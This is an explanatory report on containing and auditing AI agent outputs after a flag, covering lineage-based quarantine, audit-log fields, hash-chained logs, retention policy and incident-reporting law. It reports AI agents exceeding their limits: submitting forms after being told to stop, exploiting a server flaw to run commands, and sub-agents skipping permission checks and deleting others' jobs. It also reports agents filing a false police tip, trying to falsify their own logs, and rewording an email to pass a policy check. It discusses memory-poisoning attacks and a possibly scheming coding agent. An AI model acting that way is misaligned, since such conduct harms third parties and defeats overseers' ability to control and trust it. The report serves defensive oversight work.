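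According to Anthropic, Claude seems to have been producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The company was more careful than in July, noting that further analysis might change its view. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) quotes its warning that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. A made-up tip wastes the same amount of police time whatever the motive.

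The nine days are harder to defend than the 72. On 28 September Anthropic knew which website was involved and had the text of the tip in the transcript, which was enough for a short message to the police. In July the company had contacted the victims of much more complicated incidents three days after finding them, with a weekend in between. It may have wanted to finish reviewing similar cases first, but the police could have checked their records in the meantime.

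The report of 9 October described several other cases. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting another form, but sent it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, none of which the department considered. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation.

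Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the four break-ins, which is fair judging by their known effects. On that rating, they don't contradict the September scan, which ruled out only cases of similar or worse severity. The tip was 53 days old when Anthropic published the scan's result. Its transcript may have been outside the 481 million, or the scan may have covered it and rated it as minor. A search that ranks results by severity can easily put a false police report near the bottom because it involves no break-in.

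Anthropic immediately cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that new detection tools blocked all the disclosed cases in a test, but these were again cases the company already knew about.

Most businesses can't take their agents offline, because the agents' job is to send things to other people's systems. But they could keep a separate list of every form, email and upload that an agent sends outside the organisation, grouped by recipient. Software can usually compile this list from the tool calls without judging whether anything went wrong. A person who read it each morning could notice without a classifier that an agent in a web-browsing test had written to a murder inquiry.

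## Isolating work built on a flagged output

PyPI took down Claude Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but this didn't help the 15 systems that had already run the code. Organisations face the same problem internally when people or software use an output before anyone flags it. Anything they make from it, directly or indirectly, is a descendant of that output.

Ordinary use of an output creates descendants, which are separate items that remain when the original is deleted. An agent may save a summary of a report in its memory, or a developer may merge an agent's code, which other code then calls. A cache, which stores results so that software need not compute them again, may keep serving the old answer. One agent may also pass the output to another, which writes its own version.

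Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six systems that store agents' memories by deleting or correcting a source item or changing a tool it relied on. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained usable, and at least 92.4% of later actions still drew on outdated information.

Work built on a flagged output can also be harder to recognise as harmful than the output itself. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called SkillJack, in which poisoned records lead an agent to save a harmful skill, a procedure it can reuse. In one setup, safety checks detected 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills extracted from them. After the researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. Staff therefore can't rely on rerunning the original classifier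 to find work built on a flagged output.

Deletion works much better when the problem is a single known entry. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted one such entry and let the agent search its memory again. This removed the corruption from more than 90% of the answers the entry had affected.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the item.** Staff stop agents and tools from reading it, but keep a copy.
2. **Capture its lineage.** They save the records of what used the item and what came out, before a routine clean-up or the repair itself overwrites them.
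3. **Find the descendants.** They follow the links forward from item to item until they find nothing new. Only links that show actual use count. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, ignore links that merely show one step coming after another, because the later step may have nothing to do with the error.
4. **Suspend their use.** Staff do this for all descendants before they repair any.
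5. **Check each one.** A descendant may still be correct because it rests on other evidence.
6. **Repair or release it.** The right repair depends on the item. *MemTX* revokes a false belief but holds a summary until it can rebuild it from sound sources.
7. **Test that nothing returns.** Staff repeat the task that went wrong, both immediately and after the agent has done more work.

When Zhao and colleagues skipped step 4, repairs took about half as long, but agents could use every affected item while repairs were under way.

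Each item also has to be repaired after the items it was built from, because an email rebuilt from an uncorrected spreadsheet would repeat the error. Replacing the source helps more than only withdrawing it. On one of two sets of tasks, Zhao and colleagues could restore at most 35.6% of the repairable descendants when they supplied a corrected source, and at most 5.5% when they only deleted the old one. On the other set, the figures were 48.8% and 24.6%. Even with a correction, more than half of these items stayed out of use.

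Chen, Feng and colleagues advise quarantining an item before deleting it. Quarantine preserves the evidence, and staff can reverse it if the flag was wrong. Deleting an item in the middle of a chain can remove the only link to the items beyond it.

Not all software makes it easy to isolate a flagged record. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares several existing products, including Cognee, which doesn't return its internal record numbers when a program adds a memory, so an outside tool can't delete a single record. The paper proposes a common format for agent memory in which deletion normally hides a record but keeps it for audit, with permanent deletion available for privacy requests.

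### One false figure

The energy supplier's reporting agent writes that customers' gas use fell by 18% last year. The true figure is 8%. By the time a monitor flags the report, the false figure has reached five other places:

```
report ─┬─ summary ─┬─ stored memory        (link not recorded)
        │           └─ email to a manager   (link not recorded)
        └─ spreadsheet ── email to the gas wholesaler
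```

| Descendant | How the figure got there | Can lineage find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent condensed the report | Yes |
| Spreadsheet | Software imported the figure to plan gas purchases | Yes |
| Email to the wholesaler | The agent wrote it from the spreadsheet | Yes |
| Email to a manager | An employee read the summary and typed the figure | No |
| Stored memory | The agent saved "demand is down by almost a fifth", without a source | No |

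Staff rebuild the summary, fix the spreadsheet and send the wholesaler a correction. They then search the company's files and mail for "18%" and find the email to the manager, but not the memory, because it contains no number.

Staff can calculate completeness in two ways:

completeness over known descendants = descendants dealt with / descendants found

completeness over actual descendants = descendants dealt with / all descendants

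| Stage | Dealt with | Found | Over known | Over actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After repairing what lineage found | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| After the text search | 3 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| After correcting the second email | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% |

The text search lowers the first score from 100% to 75%, although nothing has got worse. A team judged only by that score would have a reason to stop searching. In a real incident, nobody can calculate the second score because nobody knows the total. The supplier could estimate it in a drill by putting a harmless invented figure into a test report, recording everywhere it goes, and checking how many of those places staff can find.

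Gaps in lineage matter more as chains get longer, because a missing link hides everything downstream of it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links from their records, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if finding each item required an unbroken chain of 19 links (1 − 0.99^19 = 17.4%, and 1 − 0.95^19 = 62.3%). With complete lineage, their system left no affected items in use, but it guarantees this by design, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen at a company with incomplete records.

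### Experiments on repairing memory

Wang and colleagues tested repair methods on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, a faulty memory had already led the agent to a wrong answer, and every method started with that memory identified. Their own method traces the memory's descendants, keeps those with other support and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. The last column of the table combines their two main results into the share of all cases in which the answer was right after the repair and still right when the agent tried again.

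| Method | Answer repaired | Error returned, among repaired cases | Good memories kept | Model calls per case | Repaired and stayed repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Trace and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Trace and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

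The selective method repaired the most answers at first. Redoing nearly every step gave the most lasting repairs, but it took about four times as many model calls. Wiping the memory did badly even on the repaired answers, presumably because the agent also lost information it needed.

This is good evidence about how much work to redo, but weak evidence about quarantine. Of 143 derived memories that might have needed isolating, 141 passed the check for other support, and the method quarantined none. The check is lenient because a plan passes if one unaffected source supports any part of it. The supplier's gas-purchase plan could pass because its price list was correct, even though its demand figure was wrong. The researchers also ran each method only once, mainly with an older model, GPT-4o.

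Agents find it harder to clean their own memory when nobody tells them what is wrong. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents in general terms to clean their memory, using 310 cases in 24 combinations of agent program, memory software and model. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. With the same memory software (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), the rate for doing both was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another, so an organisation has to test its own combination.

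Recording where each memory came from seems to help a great deal. Munirathinam reports that, in a test he designed himself, this information helped most in recovering a poisoned memory store.

The final test needs to check more than one place where the flagged content could remain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks separately whether an agent can reconstruct deleted information, write it back into memory or recall it in a later session. *MemoryDojo* (2026) records whether a later session retrieves the original poisoned entry, another entry with the same content, or both. If staff find only the other entry, they have removed the original but missed an entry derived from it.

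### What the survey of self-evolving agents found

The survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues covers 683 papers related to agents that change their own memory, skills or working methods as they gain experience. It found much more work on keeping bad material out and blocking its immediate effects than on repairing what was later derived from it. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and evaluations it compared, none directly tested either rollback or verified deletion, and two partly tested rollback. The comparison leaves out the repair experiments by Zhao, Wang and Chen and Xie, so it slightly understates the amount of work on repair.

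The survey argues that a claim of recovery covers only the descendants that staff have discovered. An organisation should therefore state which descendants it repaired and tested, and which stores it could not inspect. The supplier could tell the wholesaler that it had corrected four descendants but had not checked the agent's memory, which would be more useful than claiming that the error was gone.

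It also proposes letting the agent keep learning for a set number of updates after the repair, then repeating the same tests. In the supplier's case, the agent would probably pass a test on the day of the repair because it would read the corrected report. But the next report might draw on the memory that demand was "down by almost a fifth" and spread the error again. Agents can multiply bad material quickly. In one experiment the survey describes, eight planted malicious skills led agents to write between 31 and 64 new ones.

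### Back to the last clean baseline

Tracing the work built on a flagged output doesn't find other mistakes with the same cause. If a reporting agent has been misreading a column since a software update in March, every report since then may be wrong, even though none of them was built on the flagged one.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for work built on a flagged output and applies it to a fictional robot manufacturer whose AI coding agent might be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Once the company confirms this, it suspends the agent. It then traces everything the agent has contributed since the last clean baseline (the most recent version that passed verification), removes those contributions from every software build and holds them until someone has checked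 them again.

The broad scope makes sense for this threat because an agent trying to sabotage a robot could spread the harmful code over several innocent-looking changes. Following the links from one flagged change might never lead to the others.

Nobody has tested the rule. The paper lists its evidence as still "to be gathered" and proposes a drill to test how quickly the company suspends the agent, whether the quarantine catches everything and how often alarms are false. It also acknowledges two gaps. Code that passes the checks before merging stays in the build until a later analysis detects it. The quarantine also can't reach code in robots that customers have already bought, so the company would have to audit every shipped version containing the agent's work and recall products if the audit failed.

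The baseline may contain the same problem if earlier checks missed it. The rule also covers only the agent's own contributions. Employees may have written code that depends on them, and the company would need to trace that code as well.

### Broad or narrow quarantine

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 changes a day and the last clean baseline is ten days old. If the company quarantines every change since that baseline, it has 400 to check, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If lineage records show that only six changes depend on the flagged one, the company can quarantine just those seven and check them in less than two hours. But if the agent made the same mistake in 20 other changes, those stay in use. With more frequent baselines, the company would have fewer changes to quarantine under the first approach, but it would do much of the checking in advance.

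How much work to quarantine should depend mainly on the cause of the problem and how well records trace what was built on the flagged output. A narrow quarantine suits a one-off mistake when the work built on it is well recorded. A broad one is better when the cause may have affected other outputs, the agent may have acted deceptively, or the records are patchy. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face intrusion and quarantined a whole family of models.

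When the cause is still unknown, staff can hold a wide range of items that are about to have an effect, such as unsent emails, pending payments and software builds, and release them as they pass the checks. They should be more careful about suspending stored information that protects someone. If the supplier suspended all of its agent's memories because of one false figure, it might also hide a note that a household depends on medical equipment and must not lose its electricity.

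## What the audit trail must record

When the energy supplier's staff traced the false gas figure, they immediately found three of its five copies because software had recorded where the figure went. Other responses to a late flag also depend on records. The employee who responds to the alert has to see what the agent sent, to whom and with what permission, and often can't recover those details unless software stored them at the time.

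### The fields

| Field | What it holds | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output and version | The exact text or file, and the versions of the agent, model and instructions | Staff may judge a later draft, and can't find other outputs from the same faulty version |
| Recipient | Every person and system that received the output | Nobody knows whom to warn or where to look for copies |
| Tool calls | Each call, with its inputs and result | Staff know that the agent changed a database, but not what to restore |
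| Permissions | What the agent could do, for whom, and who approved it | Staff can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or the rule was too loose |
| Classifier score and version | The score, the threshold for a flag and the classifier's version, even when it raised no flag | A missed problem looks the same as a check that never ran |
| Reviewer | Who judged the flag, and what they read | Nobody knows whom to ask, or whether that person saw more than a summary |
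| Decision | What the reviewer ordered | The next shift may issue a second refund, or assume that somebody has already issued one |
| Reason | The evidence behind the decision | Nobody can learn from a wrong decision, as with OpenAI's unexplained choice of 27 June |
| Times | Delivery, flag, decision and containment | Nobody can calculate the exposure window |
| Notices sent | Whom the organisation told, when, and what they replied | An affected customer may get two warnings or none |

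A log can list every action and still be of little use. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They therefore measure separately whether an action appears in the log and whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it.

The log should also record failed attempts. In another of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the approved email, an investigator can't examine whether the agent reworded it to get past the check.

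When one agent passes work to another, the log should name both. Otherwise staff may fix the agent that made a harmful call and overlook the one that requested it.

### A complete entry

This is the supplier's entry for the misdirected bills, assuming that the email went out at 16:00:

```
Case            2026-1103-07
Output          Email E-7719, version 1, with one attachment
                File kept in restricted store until the case closes
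Agent           Support agent 4.2, instructions version 31
Recipient       Customer A, external mailbox
Other copies    A's account folder (16:03)
                A's monthly payment, set from the file (16:15)
Tool calls      find_file(customer A, bills 2025) -> file of customer B
                send_email(customer A, that file) -> accepted 16:00
                save_file(A's folder, that file)  -> saved 16:03
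Permissions     May read customer files and email the current customer
                No approval required
Earlier checks  Malware scan: ran, no flag
                Customer-number check: does not exist
Flag            16:40, offline monitor 2.8, score 0.94, threshold 0.80
Automatic step  16:40, suspended the agent's access to email
Reviewer        M. Keller, on call; read the transcript, opened the file
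Decision        16:55, flag correct; contain
Reason          Customer number in the file is B's, not A's
Containment     17:10, file and payment figure in quarantine
Notices         A at 16:58, asked to delete the file
                B at 19:00, told which details went out
Reply           A at 09:00 next day: file deleted (not verified)
Unknown         Whether A opened or forwarded the file
                Why the search returned B's file
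Integrity       Hash of previous record 71ab..., of this record c03e...
```

This entry had to be written in stages, because the fields from the reviewer onwards were still empty at 16:40. Each later step adds a new record under the same case number, and software compiles the records into one view. If Keller's decision turns out to be wrong, staff add a correction and leave the original in place.

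The entry lists what the supplier doesn't know, because a blank field could also mean nobody had checked. It leaves out B's bank details, so more staff can safely read it.

### Tamper-evident logs

An agent may try to alter the record, as an employee who has made a mistake might. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their own actions. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

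1. The software writes a record and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the next record, then calculates the next hash from the whole record, including the copied one.
3. It repeats this for every record, which links them in a chain.
4. At regular intervals it signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends a copy to a system outside the control of the people and agents in the log.
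5. An auditor recalculates the chain and compares the result with the outside copy.

If an employee changes the time of the decision from 16:55 to 16:45 to make the response look faster, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next record. The employee could quickly recalculate all the later hashes, but the last hash would then differ from the signed copy kept outside the log.

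Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist this:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: anyone with access can change records unnoticed |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder records, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | A chain of hashes reveals changes |
| 3 | Digital signatures let outsiders check the log without trusting the system that produced it |

Of the existing approaches they compared, only two protected their records in any such way.

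Even a level 3 log shows only that nobody has altered the records since the software wrote them. It does not reveal records that were false when written or actions that were never logged. An organisation needs a second source to find missing records. For example, the supplier could compare the number of emails in the agent's log with the number on its mail server. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, suggests a separate service that issues a receipt for each task before it starts, so that software can later look for receipts with no matching log entry.

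The supplier can store the email outside the log and record only its hash in the log, so that it can later erase the customer's personal data without altering the log. Someone could still recover short data, such as an account number, by trying every possible number until one produced the same hash. To prevent this, the software should add a random secret value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data.

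### Detect, enforce and recover

Nian and colleagues build their argument around a hypothetical case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. In one version, the text has meanwhile passed into a ticketing system that stripped out the execution record, so nobody can tell from the ticket how the agent produced it.

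The paper describes three mechanisms that could help:

- **Detect** works before the agent goes into use. Software scans the code and settings, and could find that the email tool keeps no structured log or that the customer query has no step for approval.
- **Enforce** works while the agent runs. A layer between the agent and its tools checks each call and writes a signed record, whether it allows the call or blocks it.
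- **Recover** works afterwards. Investigators reconstruct what happened from whatever evidence is left.

An organisation needs code scans, an enforcement layer and an audit trail because each has limits. A scan can't show what the agent will do, and the enforcement layer covers only the calls that pass through it. Investigators can't recover a field from the audit trail if nobody recorded it.

The evidence for detection comes from a scanner called Agent Audit, which reported 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because the scanner looked for security flaws, not incomplete logs. The argument is that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

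The evidence for enforcement is stronger. The Aegis filter added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the time it took to write signed and hash-chained records. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to log tool calls. Aegis identifies the agent that made a call, but often not the whole chain of agents and people behind it.

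To recover authorship, the researchers hid a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the right keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage from the text alone. In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it scored only 22% to 24% for attributing text to agents, while other methods scored at most 4%. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the other methods' lower scores suggest that the test demanded more than naming one agent. Even so, a score of 24% is far too low to settle who was responsible.

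In the email case, the signal might identify the agent that wrote the disclosing sentence, but only if the company had built the signal in beforehand. It could not show which customer record the agent had read or whether the employee had approved the email. A simpler precaution is to print a reference number in the text of every email. The number would usually be copied along with the text, and anyone who had only the ticket could use it to find the full log entry.

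The three tools appear to come from the paper's own authors, who tested them on different material. The results show that each mechanism is feasible, but not how well the three work together.

### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a single setting that switched off both a safety filter and the log of its flags. The setting was meant only for internal use, but from May 2025 to April 2026 it kept the classifiers that block help with biological weapons from running on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there.

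If the setting had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would probably have seen flags early on and asked why the exchanges had gone ahead. Because it also turned off flagging, it looked as if there was no misuse. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

The company had kept the raw transcripts, so it could have Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

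| Source of the transcript | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers | 378 | A random 30 |
| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been used for harmless or harmful purposes. This is reassuring about the transcripts they read, but it doesn't show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed. The only way to find out what the original classifiers would have flagged is to run them on the old transcripts.

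Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes two remedies. Logging should continue whether or not blocking is switched on, and staff should regularly feed the system an input it should flag. One such input a day on each platform would have exposed the fault within a day.

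### The deleted jobs

In the other failure, there was no transcript to review. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's use of AI nor covered it with automatic offline monitoring. Old instructions caused the agent to start unmonitored sub-agents that skipped permission checks. One deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage.

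Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this. The two mass deletions by Mythos Preview, by contrast, at least produced flags.

A few log fields would have narrowed the explanation. If the log had shown that a search for the sub-agent's own jobs wrongly returned other people's jobs, the cause would have been a faulty search. If it had shown a correct list with the owners' names, followed by a command to delete everything, staff would have had to take the case much more seriously. The sub-agent's instructions would also have helped, as would its written reasoning, to a lesser extent.

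The missing log also limits the repair. Staff can make permission checks harder to skip, and Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. But without knowing why the sub-agent chose those jobs, staff can't tell whether an agent with the proper permissions would make the same choice. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters. An organisation that doesn't log every agent should prioritise those with access to sensitive systems.

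### How long to keep it

Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations only because it still had them. If it had deleted each transcript after 30 days, it would have had only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges left when it found the fault in April, assuming they came in at a steady rate.

Many business customers want zero data retention, which means their AI supplier doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. The customer can still keep its own log, but the supplier can't search old requests for signs of harm.

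Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question may be innocent, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

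Customers had good reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many work under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. When a new company stores their data, they also need new contracts and have to notify their own customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also cites data protection and sovereignty requirements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, though it doesn't forbid a 30-day log as such.

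To address these concerns, Anthropic limited access to the stored conversations. No employee can read them by default, and every human review creates a log entry that reviewers can't suppress or change. The company still expected the policy to be unpopular and a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

On 19 August OpenAI confirmed that it would continue to offer zero data retention to eligible business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, and that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. Its proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The data stay on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI, encrypted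 with keys the customer controls. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

Anthropic announced a similar design in September and gave eligible customers zero retention on two of its models until the design was ready. It began rolling out an early version on 23 November. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but they can keep them in their own cloud storage under their own keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If it finds a possible attack, it sends the customer an alert with details of the transcripts and alerts Anthropic without giving it access to the data.

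The two companies now agree that somebody has to keep the data for a while, and they disagree much less than in June about who. The new arrangement works well when an outsider has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but less well when the customer, or the employee who handles its alerts, is misusing the model. Anthropic would then know that its software had raised an alert, but it couldn't read the transcripts to check whether the customer was right to dismiss the alert.

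Thirty days is also short compared with how long some harm goes unnoticed. Anthropic found the false murder tip after 72 days. The tip came from one of its own tests, which the 30-day rule doesn't cover, but a customer's transcript of the same age would have been deleted six weeks earlier unless it had already been flagged. A patient attacker can also avoid detection by spacing out requests. If a monitor needs five related requests to recognise a pattern and the attacker sends one every ten days, the fifth arrives 40 days after the first, which has already been deleted.

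An organisation that runs agents can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different parts of its log. The supplier could delete the full text of ordinary emails after 30 days, keep the text of flagged ones until the case closes, and keep the short entries for a year, or longer if the law requires it. If B discovered a fraud in month five, staff could still see from the entry when B's file had gone to A and what the supplier had done about it. This would work even if the monitor had missed the email, as long as the tool calls in the entry showed whose file the agent had attached.

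## Legal duties to correct, withdraw and report

A stored answer can also decide a legal claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The airline did not allow this and refused Moffatt a refund. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline lost in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

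Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. For this claim, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal did not state a separate duty to correct a wrong answer later. But customers may rely on an answer for days or weeks, so an early correction can reduce what the company owes. Moffatt booked the flight out on the day of the chat and the flight home five days later.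 The flight home cost about $340 more than the reduced fare, which was roughly half the loss. If Air Canada had noticed the error and written to Moffatt within those five days, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before booking the return.

The correction also has to reach the customer. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, a company that only corrects its chatbot has done nothing for people who already have the wrong answer. Air Canada admitted the "misleading words" 89 days after the chat, once Moffatt had sent it the screenshot, and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, but it applied ordinary negligence law to a chatbot, and they could easily do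 the same.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with faulty systems rather than single wrong answers. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, in which AI can be a safety component. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The energy supplier's support agent is probably not high-risk, so the misdirected bills would trigger none of the following duties.

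- **Logs.** Deployers keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Providers have a similar duty.
- **Monitoring.** Deployers also watch how the system operates and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. If a deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report serious incidents.
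- **Correction.** Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it back from existing ones. The provider must tell distributors and deployers, and also the authorities if the system presents a risk.
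- **Serious-incident reports.** Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or reasonably likely did. There is also a final deadline, which depends on the harm.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it tells the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pausing the agent and saving a copy is safe, but rewriting the agent's instructions to see what went wrong could break this rule.

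Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before many of them were due to start. It postponed the duties on logs, monitoring and correction to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

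The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, so providers have formally had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. The article binds hardly anyone so far, though, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. It also exempts systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and gives those meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The provider of an agent on sale today therefore probably won't have to report serious incidents before the end of 2027. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so the exemption may not last long after that, but companies and regulators could well disagree about when a new model counts as a significant change.

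### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most powerful models that companies release. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 does. All the deadlines in the table run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

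| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

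The Next Web points out a gap in these rules. They apply once a company places a model on the market, but an internal model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI may still have had to report the small part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. But a company that tested only unreleased models could cause the same harm and have no duty to the AI Office under Article 55.

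### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

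Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds, and California's list is essentially the same:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaped control.
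- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
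| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |

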